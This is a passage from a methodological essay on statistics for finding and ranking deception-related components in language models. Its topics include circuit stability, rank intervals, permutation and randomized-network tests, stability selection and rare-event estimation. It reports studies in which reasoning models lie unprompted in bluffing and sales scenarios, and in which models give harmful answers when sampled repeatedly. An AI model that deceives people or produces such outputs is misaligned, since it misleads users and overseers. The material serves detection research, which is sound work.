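Many of the bootstrap circuits were also poor explanations. On names and verbs, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts, so researchers would have little reason to publish them, even if they were stable. GPT-2 small is a better test because its circuits for names disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts. The overlap between those circuits was still just 0.67.

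The choice of method can matter even more than the data. For Llama Instruct on the years task, one version of the method found 28 connections and another found 10, with only three in common, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the two circuits' outputs differed from the full model's at similar rates, on 19% and 20% of prompts. This would be expected if the model had several sufficient pathways. When the researchers varied many settings at once on GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and the most common one appeared in 91.5% of circuits. A small core of connections may therefore be stable while the rest change with the settings.

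Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Two circuits of ten connections would have to share at least nine to pass, because sharing eight gives an overlap of only 0.67. In the table, only the single-connection circuit passes under the bootstrap. But very large circuits pass easily, because even two random selections of 95% of a model's connections have an overlap of about 0.90. The overlap therefore means little unless the circuit's size is also known.

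All three tasks follow simple rules and have easily checked answers. Lies differ more in subject and motive, so a component's effect may vary more from one lie to another, but the study didn't test this.

### Leaving out the unstable parts

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) propose including only components that keep appearing when the data change. Their method deletes each example with a fixed probability $p$, searches for a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each run counts as a vote for the components it selects and against the rest. The method includes a component if, based on the votes, there is high confidence that the search would select it in more than a share $\tau$ of such subsets. It rejects a component if the votes against it are equally clear, and otherwise abstains. The method resembles stability selection, which the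 next section covers, but adds a mathematical guarantee.

The guarantee concerns what happens if someone changes $r$ of the examples. A random subset contains none of the changed examples with probability $p^r$, and in that case the search gives the same result as before. A component's share of the votes can therefore change by at most $1 - p^r$. A component with more than $\tau$ of the votes keeps its majority as long as

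$$1 - p^r \le \tau - 0.5, \quad \text{so } r \le \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p}$$

For image classifiers, the researchers used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which allows one changed image. That image would be in 40% of the subsets, so a component's share could fall from 96% to 56%. This is still a majority but below 95%, so the method would abstain. The argument therefore rules out a switch from "in" to "out", but it doesn't fully support the paper's claim that the certified circuit stays unchanged.

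On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, certified circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973. Anani and colleagues ran their method 40 times on the same images, changing only the seed that determined the random deletions. Each run combined 1,000 votes, so close agreement is unsurprising. The overlap for bootstrapped language circuits was much lower, at 0.561, but the two figures measure different things. In a harder test, Anani and colleagues searched for circuits again on other image collections. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, except on a collection of unfamiliar objects, where the overlap varied widely for both.

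The certified circuits were also smaller and more accurate. On ImageNet, they kept 34% of the candidate components and classified 95% of images correctly. Ordinary circuits kept 70% of the components and classified 83% correctly. However, the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. On deliberately difficult photographs, the full model scored 7% and the certified circuits scored 94%, so these circuits don't reproduce what the model does.

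The language experiments used GPT-2 small. On the years task, certification reduced the circuit from 4% of the connections to 1%, or about 325, with no loss of accuracy. The stated guarantee covers changes to up to 50 of the 100 prompts. But it relies on deleting each prompt with 99% probability, which leaves one prompt per subset on average and none in 37% of subsets. It isn't clear how much the votes from such small subsets reveal about a circuit found from all 100 prompts.

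Abstaining can leave important components out of the certified circuit. Suppose two heads do the same job, and the search picks one in half of the subsets and the other in the rest. Neither gets 95% of the votes, so the circuit contains neither, although the model needs one of them.

Components that matter only for an unusual kind of lie have a similar problem. Suppose five of 100 lies work by omission, and one head matters only for those five. With a deletion probability of 0.6, about 8% of subsets contain none of them. Even if the search found the head in all the remaining subsets, the head would get only 92% of the votes, and the method would abstain on it. With 50 images per class, the method abstained on 50% to 75% of components when the researchers asked for stronger guarantees. Using more images solved this, but more examples of rare lies may not be available.

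In the ordinary circuit for digital watches, the components the method abstained on responded mostly to hands and wrists, so leaving them out improved the circuit. If every photograph of a watch had included a wrist, the method would probably have kept them.

### Why resampled ranks mislead

A claim that a head is among the ten most important is a claim about its rank. An obvious bootstrap method for estimating the uncertainty of a rank can produce intervals that are much too narrow. It draws bootstrap datasets, ranks the heads in each, and reports the middle 95% of each head's ranks. Statisticians have studied this method for rankings of schools, hospitals and journals.

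The rank of component $j$ is one plus the number of components with higher scores:

$$\text{rank}_j = 1 + \sum_{k \ne j} \mathbf{1}[\text{score}_k > \text{score}_j]$$

Each term in the formula for a rank jumps from 0 to 1 when one score passes another. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) identifies this jump as the reason bootstrapped ranks are overconfident when scores nearly tie.

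Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, give an example with five components whose true scores are equal. In new data, each is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 5, so its average rank is 3. But if one component happened to score one standard error above the other four in the original data, the bootstrap treats that lead as real. Each of the others overtakes it in only about 24% of resamples, so the leading component's average rank is just under 2, and the variance of its rank is 1.4 instead of 2. The bootstrap therefore ranks the component too highly and understates how much its rank would vary in new data.

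The problem gets worse with more components. If 50 heads have equal true effects, the one that ranks first by chance will typically score more than two standard errors above the average. It will stay in the top half in nearly every resample, although a new dataset would put it there only half of the time. Collecting more prompts doesn't solve this for exact ties, because the head's chance lead and the variation between resamples shrink together.

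One remedy is to draw resamples smaller than the original dataset, which makes the bootstrap less sensitive to small leads. But this method requires choosing a resample size. Hall and Miller used 35.5% of each school's exams when ranking 75 Australian schools by exam results. The intervals became 58% longer on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using the bootstrap for ranks at all.

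The difference between two scores has no such jump, so resampling differences is safer. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) builds intervals for all the differences together and derives the ranks from them. This method remains valid in large samples no matter how many scores tie.

### Comparing components in pairs

*Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2024) also derives ranks from differences between scores. Neuhof and Benjamini developed the method for the inputs of ordinary prediction models, but it needs only a table with one score per component and example, which attribution patching also produces. It extends a method from *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) to correlated scores, and the effects of heads on the same prompts are usually correlated.

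For each pair of components, the method calculates the difference between their effects on each example and tests whether the average difference is zero. This removes variation that both components share, such as variation from some lies being easier to disrupt than others. Suppose a team scores five heads on 100 independent lies. The average effects are 1.9 for head A, 1.5 for B, 1.4 for C, 1.1 for D and 0.4 for E, and the average difference between any two heads has a standard error of 0.2.

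Comparing every pair of the five heads takes ten tests. Running each at the 5% level would give far more than a 5% chance of at least one false positive, so the team needs a correction. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

| Pair | Difference | Standard errors | p-value | Must be at most |
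|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 1.5 | 7.5 | <0.0001 | 0.0050 |
| B and E | 1.1 | 5.5 | <0.0001 | 0.0056 |
| C and E | 1.0 | 5.0 | <0.0001 | 0.0063 |
| A and D | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0071 |
| D and E | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.0007 | 0.0083 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.014 | 0.0100 (fails) |
| A and B | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.048 | |
| B and D | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.048 | |
| C and D | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.14 | |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | |

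The first five differences pass. The best rank a head could have is one plus the number of heads significantly above it, and the worst is five minus the number significantly below it. No head is significantly above A and two are significantly below it, so A's rank is between 1 and 3.

| Head | Average effect | Possible ranks, no correction | Possible ranks, Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
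| B | 1.5 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 1.4 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 1.1 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| E | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |

With the correction, there is a less than 5% chance that any of the five significant results is wrong, and so at least 95% confidence that all five intervals hold simultaneously. The team can therefore look at the table before deciding which heads to write about.

Here the data support the claim that heads A, B, C and D are the top four. The ranking puts A and B first, but the data don't support naming any top two, because each of the four heads could be in it and none is certain to be.

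These intervals are cautious. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, they contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, although the target was 90%. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) offers a more powerful test for narrower claims, such as "A has the largest effect". One failed comparison with another head is enough to reject this claim, so the test needs no correction for the number of pairs. It must still account for the team having chosen A after seeing the scores. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the test is equivalent to an ordinary two-sided test between the top two heads. The p-value for A and B is just under 0.05, so A passes as the single most important head, even though its Holm interval extends to rank 3.

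The same approach can test a set of top-ranked heads by comparing every head in the set with every head outside it. In the example, it confirms the top four as a set, but not the top two or the top three. The test assumes that the scores are independent, but scores for heads tested on the same lies often won't be. In the researchers' own experiments, some of which had mildly correlated scores, the error rates stayed within the chosen limits.

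Even this test often can't confirm which component ranks first. For a credit-scoring model with 20 inputs, Goldwasser and Hooker failed to verify the top input at the 5% level in more than a quarter of the cases they examined. Their uncertainty came from random sampling in calculating the scores, so more computing time would reduce it. A team studying lies may instead need to collect more examples of lies. The number required grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two components' scores, and separating B from C in the example would take about 1,540 lies even without a correction for multiple tests.

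### "These ten features drive deception"

The claim that ten features are the most important can mean that changing them together changes how often the model deceives. Researchers can test this directly on new examples, as they did when they weakened ten transcoder features and made Qwen3 4B reveal its secret word. The claim can also mean that these ten matter more than any other features, which requires evidence about how the features rank.

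Merrill and Srivastava have good evidence for the first kind of claim. They placed four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception, such as a card game with bluffing and the sale of a defective used car, but did not tell them to deceive. They looked for sentences in the models' reasoning after which a deceptive outcome became much more likely. For each such sentence, they patched the heads with activations from an honest alternative and measured how much less probable the deceptive sentence became.

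They ranked the heads by attribution patching on the card game and chose the smallest group of top-ranked heads that, when patched, at least halved this probability on validation examples. The groups contained 8, 32, 64 and 128 heads in the four models, so the researchers probably tried only powers of two. Patching the same heads in the other four situations reduced the probability by 31% to 77%. Patching random groups of the same size usually reduced it by less than 15%, though in one model the reduction reached about 27%.

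Success in four new situations is stronger evidence that the group matters than any interval calculated from the card game alone. But it doesn't show that these are the most important heads. Outperforming a random group is easy if many of the model's heads have no effect on deception. A more informative control would be the next 32 heads in the ranking. If they worked nearly as well as the first 32, the cutoff at 32 would be largely arbitrary.

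The main text gives no confidence intervals for the heads' ranks and doesn't report whether resampling the data would yield the same heads. No published attribution of deception seems to report such intervals.

Calculating them for a whole model would be demanding. The model with 32 selected heads has about 780 in total, which makes roughly 300,000 pairs, so the largest difference would have to exceed five standard errors to pass Holm's first step. A large SAE with 65,536 features would have over two billion pairs and a threshold of nearly seven standard errors. A team can reduce the number of pairs by using one set of lies to discard components with little effect and another set to rank the rest. It can also test only whether the chosen components rank above all the others. Claims about regions of a model, like the one in *Representations in Motion* about layers 13 to 15, are less sensitive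 to near-ties, since two heads in the same region can swap ranks without changing the conclusion.

Even a rank known with certainty can mislead if the score measures each component separately. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce a lie. Patching one changes nothing because the other still produces the lie, so both score zero and rank at the bottom, even though patching both would stop it. Testing promising heads in groups can reveal such backups.

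The team can compute rank intervals without new model runs if it has saved every component's score on every lie. If several lies come from the same scenario, the team should first average the scores within each scenario, because the paired tests assume independent examples. The intervals still describe approximate scores, and more data won't remove an error in the gradient approximation. Exact patching is practical for the few dozen heads near the cutoff, so the team can use it to check whether their order holds.

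## Which of thousands of candidate features are more than chance?

A team that looks for a deception feature in an SAE chooses among thousands of candidates. Suppose it has 10 lies and 10 honest answers, and every feature gives each answer a score, with no ties. If a feature has nothing to do with lying, any ten of the 20 answers are equally likely to get its ten highest scores. There are

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

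such groups of ten, and only one of them consists of the ten lies. An unrelated feature therefore has a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking every lie above every honest answer. Among 131,072 unrelated features, about 0.7 would do so on average, or 1.4 if the team also accepts features that rank every lie below every honest answer.

Real SAE features are inactive on most text, so many answers tie at zero. Stable features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* are active on an average of 0.44% of tokens. If those tokens are scattered at random, such a feature will be active somewhere in a 50-token answer about 20% of the time. It can separate the two groups perfectly only if it is active on all ten lies, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10 million. The expected number of perfect features then falls from 0.7 to about 0.002.

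Weaker matches are still common by chance. At the same 20% activation rate, about 460 of the 131,072 features would be active on at least five of the lies and none of the honest answers. Someone who reads those 460 labels will probably find a few that sound like deception.

More examples reduce the highest score expected by chance, but slowly. With 20 lies and 20 honest answers, a perfect ranking by chance is practically impossible, but the best of 131,072 features unrelated to lying would still have an AUROC close to 0.9, assuming no ties. With 100 of each, it would have an AUROC of about 0.68.

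### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how good the best feature would look if there were nothing to find. The team assigns the labels "lie" and "honest" to the answers at random, repeats the whole search, and records the best score. After many such runs, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{exceedances}}{1 + \text{runs}}$$

where the exceedances are the runs whose best score was at least as high as the real one. Adding 1 to both counts treats the real labels as one more possible arrangement, so the p-value is never zero. Shuffling the labels leaves the correlations between features intact, so the test doesn't require independent features.

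In the example with 10 lies, 10 honest answers and no ties, about half of the shuffles would produce at least one feature that perfectly separates lies from honest answers if the features were independent. Even a feature with an AUROC of 1 would then have a p-value of about 0.5.

The Bonferroni correction is simpler and divides the 5% level by the number of features. With 131,072 features, a p-value has to be below 1 in 2.6 million. No feature can achieve that on 10 lies and 10 honest answers, because the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 184,756. A feature that ranks every lie above every honest answer would just pass with 12 of each, or with three lies and 249 honest answers. Extra honest answers did little for the precision of an AUROC, but they help a great deal here because each one makes it less likely that a feature would produce such a ranking by chance.

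Answers from the same scenario have to share a label in every shuffle. If the ten lies come from five scenarios and the ten honest answers from five others, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below 0.004.

A low p-value means that the feature's association with the label is probably not due to chance, but a feature that responds to a confounder can produce a low p-value just as easily.

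### Choosing on one half, testing on the other

Another way to handle a large search is to split the data. The team chooses a feature using one half and tests only that feature on the other half, so the test needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

Selecting features on one half of the examples and testing them on the other works well when examples are plentiful. With ten lies and ten honest answers, each half has five of each, and an unrelated feature with no tied values has a 1 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly. About 520 of 131,072 unrelated features would do so in the first half, and a real deception feature would be tied with them. Testing the whole group on the second half would still leave about two unrelated features that separate both halves perfectly.

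In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models for individual neurons that respond to any of over 100 properties of text. They shortlisted neurons by the difference in average activation between texts with and without a property, refitted a classifier to a few of them, and scored it on held-out text. They warn that the result depends on the negative examples, the texts without the property. If the data contain only people's names, a neuron for politicians looks the same as one for politics in general. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron for politicians looks the same as one for people. The held-out text has the same kind of negative examples, so testing on it can't reveal the mistake.

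Precision and recall can also help show what a neuron represents. A neuron with high recall but low precision for a property may represent something broader than that property, while a neuron with high precision but low recall may represent something narrower. For example, a "deception" feature that is active on every lie but also on half of the fiction may represent invented content.

### Accepting some false discoveries

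The corrections so far limit the chance of even one false discovery. A team that only wants leads to follow up could instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the features it selects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and keeps those $k$ features. For it to keep 100 of 131,072 features at a rate $\alpha$ of 10%, the hundredth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.000076. Unrelated features would produce about ten p-values that small, which is 10% of the 100.

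Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled this rate for SAE features with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but it carries no extra information about the label. Enkhbayar fitted one classifier to the originals and the copies together, and calculated for each feature

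$$W = |\text{weight of the original}| - |\text{weight of the copy}|$$

An irrelevant feature's $W$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of features with $W$ below $-t$ estimates how many irrelevant ones have $W$ above $t$. The cutoff is the lowest $t$ at which this estimate, plus one, is at most 10% of the number of features with $W$ above $t$.

The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews using 4,096 sentences and an SAE with 32,768 features on a small Pythia model. The method kept 129 of the 512 features tested. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry relevant information and 75% do not, but the second half doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail when it is weak or when another feature already carries the same information. The 10% is an average over repetitions, not a limit for these 129 features. It also relies on copies drawn from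 a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE features are zero most of the time.

The method needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar first discarded all but the 512 most active features. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this can discard rare but important features. A feature for a model's own lies would probably be among them.

### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes replacing the shuffled labels with randomized networks. Researchers give the model new random weights, run the same method on it, and repeat this many times. The p-value formula is the same, with each randomized model counting as one run. Twenty runs can give a p-value as low as 0.048, and 100 runs can give one as low as 0.0099.

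Whether a probe's result counts as more than chance depends on what it is compared with. Linear probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their randomized copies. A third test used Pythia 160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The word embeddings explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed them. After randomized layers processed them, this fell to about 38%, and the last layers of the trained model explained significantly more than that.

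A randomized network still passes on information about which words a text contains, so a probe of that network can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. A probe that beats guessing on BERT therefore isn't evidence that training taught BERT to represent sentiment, though BERT may well represent it.

SAEs have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on trained and randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the larger models, the explanations for randomized networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. In a control where every token got a new random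 vector each time it occurred, the scores were close to chance.

The features themselves did differ, in that those in randomized models mostly responded to a single token, while those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A good explanation score is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents deception, because the feature may only be active on the word "secret".

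Truth probes did much better in this kind of test. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on true and false statements about animals. With the trained weights of Llama 3.1 8B, all four had an AUROC of 1.0. With random weights, they scored 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.58. Individual words reveal little about whether such a statement is true, so a randomized network gives the probe almost no useful information. The experiment covers only one layer and one set of statements, and a single randomized model can't give a p-value below 0.5, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the result is more than chance.

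Deception probes could do worse on this test than truth probes. Many of them learn from prompts that tell the model to be honest or dishonest, so the two kinds of prompt differ in their wording. If a probe could separate these prompts in a randomized network, its success on the trained model would not be evidence that the model represents deception.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
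|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A chance match among the candidates | Anything that goes together with the label |
| Held-out half | A chance match in the first half | Anything that goes together with the label in both halves |
| Randomized network | Information that was already in the words | Other things the model learned, such as how likely an answer is |

The last row applies to the confounders in the persona experiments. A model has to learn which answers are likely and which follow the prompt, so a probe that detects either property would do much better on the trained model than on a randomized one.

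*The Dead Salmons* lists other comparisons, including partly trained models and randomly rotated activations. Rotation mixes the neurons but preserves the geometry of the activations, so an ordinary linear probe does equally well before and after it. Comparing against rotated activations can therefore test whether a particular neuron matters, but not whether a direction exists.

### Stability selection

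*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) takes a different approach and limits the number of false selections by checking how often a search returns the same features. The team draws a random half of its examples and uses a selection method to choose about $q$ of the $p$ features. A common method is a regression that penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. The team repeats the draw and the selection about 100 times and keeps the features chosen in at least a share $\pi$ of the halves. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that values of $\pi$ between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar results.

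Researchers tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, looking for genes that affect how much vitamin B2 it makes. They shuffled the measurements of all but six of the 4,088 genes, so choosing any shuffled gene was a mistake. An ordinary regression, with its penalty set in the usual way, included 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. When the researchers also varied the penalty on each gene at random, all six unshuffled genes stood out before any shuffled one.

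If $V$ is the number of irrelevant features that the method keeps, its expected value has a limit:

$$E[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, gave a short proof for a variant that draws the halves in pairs with no examples in common. Suppose there are 50 pairs, and the method chose a feature in 90 of the 100 halves. The ten halves where it didn't choose the feature belong to at most ten pairs, so it chose the feature in both halves of at least 40 pairs. In general, if the method chose a feature in a share $\pi$ of the halves, it chose that feature in both halves of at least a share $2\pi - 1$ of the pairs.

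That is very unlikely for an irrelevant feature. If the method chooses the feature in a random half with probability $q/p$, it chooses it in both halves of a pair with probability $(q/p)^2$, because the halves contain different examples. The share of pairs in which this happens is never negative and has mean $(q/p)^2$, so by Markov's inequality it reaches $2\pi - 1$ with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$. Summing over $p$ features gives the bound.

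For an SAE with 16,384 features, $q = 50$ and $\pi = 0.9$,

$$E[V] \le \frac{50^2}{0.8 \times 16{,}384} \approx 0.19$$

The chance of even one false selection is then at most 19%. As *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out, the bound applies to the expected number of false selections, which can be greater than one. With $q = 200$, the limit is about 3, so if the method kept five features, the bound would give little reason to trust any of them. To keep the limit at or below one, the method can choose no more than 114 features per half.

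### What the bound assumes

The original proof assumes that the method is no worse than guessing and is equally likely to choose any irrelevant feature. The second assumption is unrealistic for SAE features, because some are active thousands of times as often as others.

Shah and Samworth's proof needs neither assumption, and it holds even for a single pair of halves. However, their bound is for a different kind of mistake. It limits the number of selected features that the method would choose in a random half with a probability of $q/p$ or less. The bound doesn't cover irrelevant features that the method chooses more often than that.

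They also derived tighter bounds from mild assumptions about how the selection frequencies are distributed. On gene measurements from tumors and healthy tissue, with the limit at 0.1 and $q = 8$, the method kept an average of 0.5 genes under the original bound and 2.3 under the tighter one. In their several hundred simulations, the tighter bound failed once, with an average of 1.034 false selections against a limit of 1.

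A feature's selection frequency estimates how often the method would choose it from half as much data, so a frequency of 0.9 doesn't mean that the feature has a 90% chance of being real. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) found in simulations that these frequencies are also biased estimates of how often the method would choose a feature from a new dataset of the original size.

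### When there are only ten lies

The team should draw lies and honest answers separately, as with the bootstrap, so that every half contains five of the ten lies. Shah and Samworth did the same with tumors and healthy tissue.

Even then, the method may find nothing. With five lies and five honest answers per half, about 520 of 131,072 features that are unrelated to deception and have no tied values will separate the two groups perfectly by chance. If the method chooses 50 of the perfect features at random, it will choose a real deception feature in only about 10% of the halves, far too few to reach the cutoff. The bound still holds because the method keeps no features. With five lies and 500 honest answers per half, there would be almost no chance matches, so a team with few lies should collect as many honest answers as it can.

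A feature for only one kind of lie has a further disadvantage, as in Certified Circuits. If two of the ten lies are omissions, 22% of the halves contain neither omission, so a feature for only omissions can't reach a cutoff of 0.9.

A feature for a confounder present in every lie could have a selection frequency of 1. It wouldn't count as a false selection under the bound, because the method would select it far more often than $q/p$.

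### Features that split the vote

Two near-identical features that both detect lies can split the vote, as two interchangeable heads can in Certified Circuits. If the method selects only one of them in each half, each gets about 50% of the votes, and neither reaches a 90% cutoff.

This could happen often in SAEs, where Lim and colleagues found that the most reproducible features tend to have close neighbors. Information about deception may also be spread across many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fitted a probe for deceptive answers to factual questions, removed its direction, and fitted another. They found about 20 directions carrying information about deception in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in some larger models.

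Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often the method chooses at least one feature from a group. If the two near-identical features were in one group, that group would get all the votes. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analyzing genetic sequences, applies this to clusters of features, using the number of clusters for $p$ and the average number chosen for $q$. The team should form the groups without looking at the labels, and can claim only that some feature in the group matters.

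Grouping features weakens the bound by reducing $p$. If 16,384 features form 4,000 groups and the method still chooses 50 per half, the bound rises from 0.19 to 0.78 false selections. *SeqMaestro* warns that the bound becomes meaningless with very few groups. With ten groups, five chosen per half and a cutoff of 0.6, it is 12.5 false selections, which is more than the number of groups.

Another remedy is to give the method only some of the features in each draw, as *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) does. If each feature is available in half of the draws, one of the two near-identical features will often be available without the other. The method would then select each feature in about 75% of the draws that include it, which is enough for a cutoff of 0.6 but not for 0.9.

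### Whole scenarios

The proof relies on the two halves of a pair being independent. If a team has 1,000 lies from 20 scenarios and splits them at random, both halves will contain lies from nearly every scenario. A feature that responds to a company name in one scenario can then be useful in both halves, and the method may choose it repeatedly. The team should instead put each scenario entirely in one half, which leaves ten scenarios per half.

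*CoLaDAG* (2026) examined links between gut bacteria using four observations per mouse. When the researchers resampled whole mice, the typical link found in the main analysis appeared in only 45% of the resamples. They treat all their links as exploratory.

### Stability selection on language models

The closest use to deception is a study of invented references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) searched 1,769,472 candidate neurons in Qwen 2.5 32B for ones that predict errors in the citations the model writes. For each part of a citation, they fitted a sparse classifier to 20 random half-samples and kept the neurons it chose in more than 60% of them. They then used those whose activity went with errors: 224 for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for journals or conferences, and 30 for DOIs, the codes that identify publications.

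They say the bound is well below one. At a cutoff of 0.6, that is true if the classifier chose fewer than about 595 neurons per half on average, but the main text doesn't say how many it chose. The original bound also applies to the average over all possible halves, whereas they used 20. Drawing the halves in pairs would have solved that. The better evidence is that no neuron passed the cutoff when they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels.

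The selection is therefore unlikely to be mostly chance, but the evidence that these neurons cause errors is weaker. Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, which is barely more than one standard error with about 100 citations per condition. Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced that share to 59.9%. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold cut correct titles to 4.7%, but it also reduced correct author lists from 17.5% to zero and correct DOIs from 54.6% to 2.4%. It may simply have damaged the model's ability to write citations.

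In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) used a similar procedure without the error bound. They looked for neurons that distinguish AI-written from human-written text, and kept those that a sparse classifier chose in at least 12 of 15 runs. This left 45 to 62 of 9,216 neurons, depending on which model wrote the text. But any two runs shared at least three quarters of their training texts, so they could agree more easily than runs on separate halves of the data.

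Copying these neurons' values from AI-written texts into human-written ones changed the detector's answer 10 to 16 times as often as copying random neurons' values did. But the answer changed for only 1% to 8% of the texts, and replacing the neurons' values with their averages reduced the detector's accuracy little. Other neurons evidently carry much of the same information. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) notes more generally that features excluded by stability selection may still be informative.

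No study seems to have applied stability selection with its error bound to features for deception.

### Ten lies and twenty candidates

A team with only ten spontaneous lies could save them for testing and use a thousand instructed lies to choose 20 candidate features, applying stability selection to whole scenarios.

Dividing the 5% level by 20 gives a threshold of 0.0025. On ten lies and ten honest answers, a feature without ties passes with an AUROC of 0.87. An on-or-off feature passes if it is active on seven of the lies and none of the honest answers. On the same answers, even a perfect feature would have failed if it were one of 131,072 candidates. The test also shows whether a feature the team found in instructed lies responds to anything besides the instruction.

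This approach would miss a feature that is active only in spontaneous lies, because the candidates come from instructed ones. The team could add features whose labels mention concealment or pretense, as long as it chooses them before looking at the ten lies. But testing 100 candidates instead of 20 would raise the required AUROC for a feature without ties from 0.87 to 0.92.

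## How can the rate of a behavior too rare to sample be estimated?

A team that has found ten spontaneous lies may also want to know how often its model tells them. The obvious method is to collect $n$ answers and divide the number of lies by $n$. If the true rate is $p$, the standard error relative to that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of lies, an error of 10% requires about 100 lies. If the model lies once in a million answers, the team needs about 100 million answers. With only 100,000, the team has a 90% chance of seeing no lies, and if it sees any, its estimate will be at least ten times too high. Yet a model that answers a billion queries a day would lie about a thousand times a day at this rate.

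### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A model's overall rate of lying is the average probability of a lie across all prompts in use. A rate of one in a million could arise because one prompt in a million contains a trigger that always makes the model lie, or because the model has a one-in-a-million chance of lying on every prompt. Sampling many answers to the same ordinary prompt could eventually reveal the random lies, but never the triggered ones.

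*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing a single answer per prompt can miss. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable next token. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, a judge model found at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

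### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a version of the model biased to show the behavior often, and then corrects for the bias. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model writes answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the biased version does. Each sampled lie gets the weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, and the estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples, honest ones included.

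Suppose a model lies in two ways:

| Kind of lie | Rate in the original model | Rate in the biased version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 8 in a million | 40% | 0.00002 |
| Omission | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 |

A thousand samples from the biased version contain about 500 lies, so the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 10 in a million, which is the correct rate. Its relative error is about 3%, and plain sampling would need about 100 million answers to match that precision.

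The original model must assign a probability to each answer, but it doesn't have to produce any lies itself. For text, the weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the biased version does, the weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131.

Now suppose a different biased version fabricates half the time but omits only once in 10,000 answers. The weights are 0.000016 for a fabrication and 0.02 for an omission. A thousand samples will usually contain no omissions, and the estimate will be about 20% too low. If they contain one, the estimate will be nearly three times the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average over many runs, but a single run can be far off.

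The usual check is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

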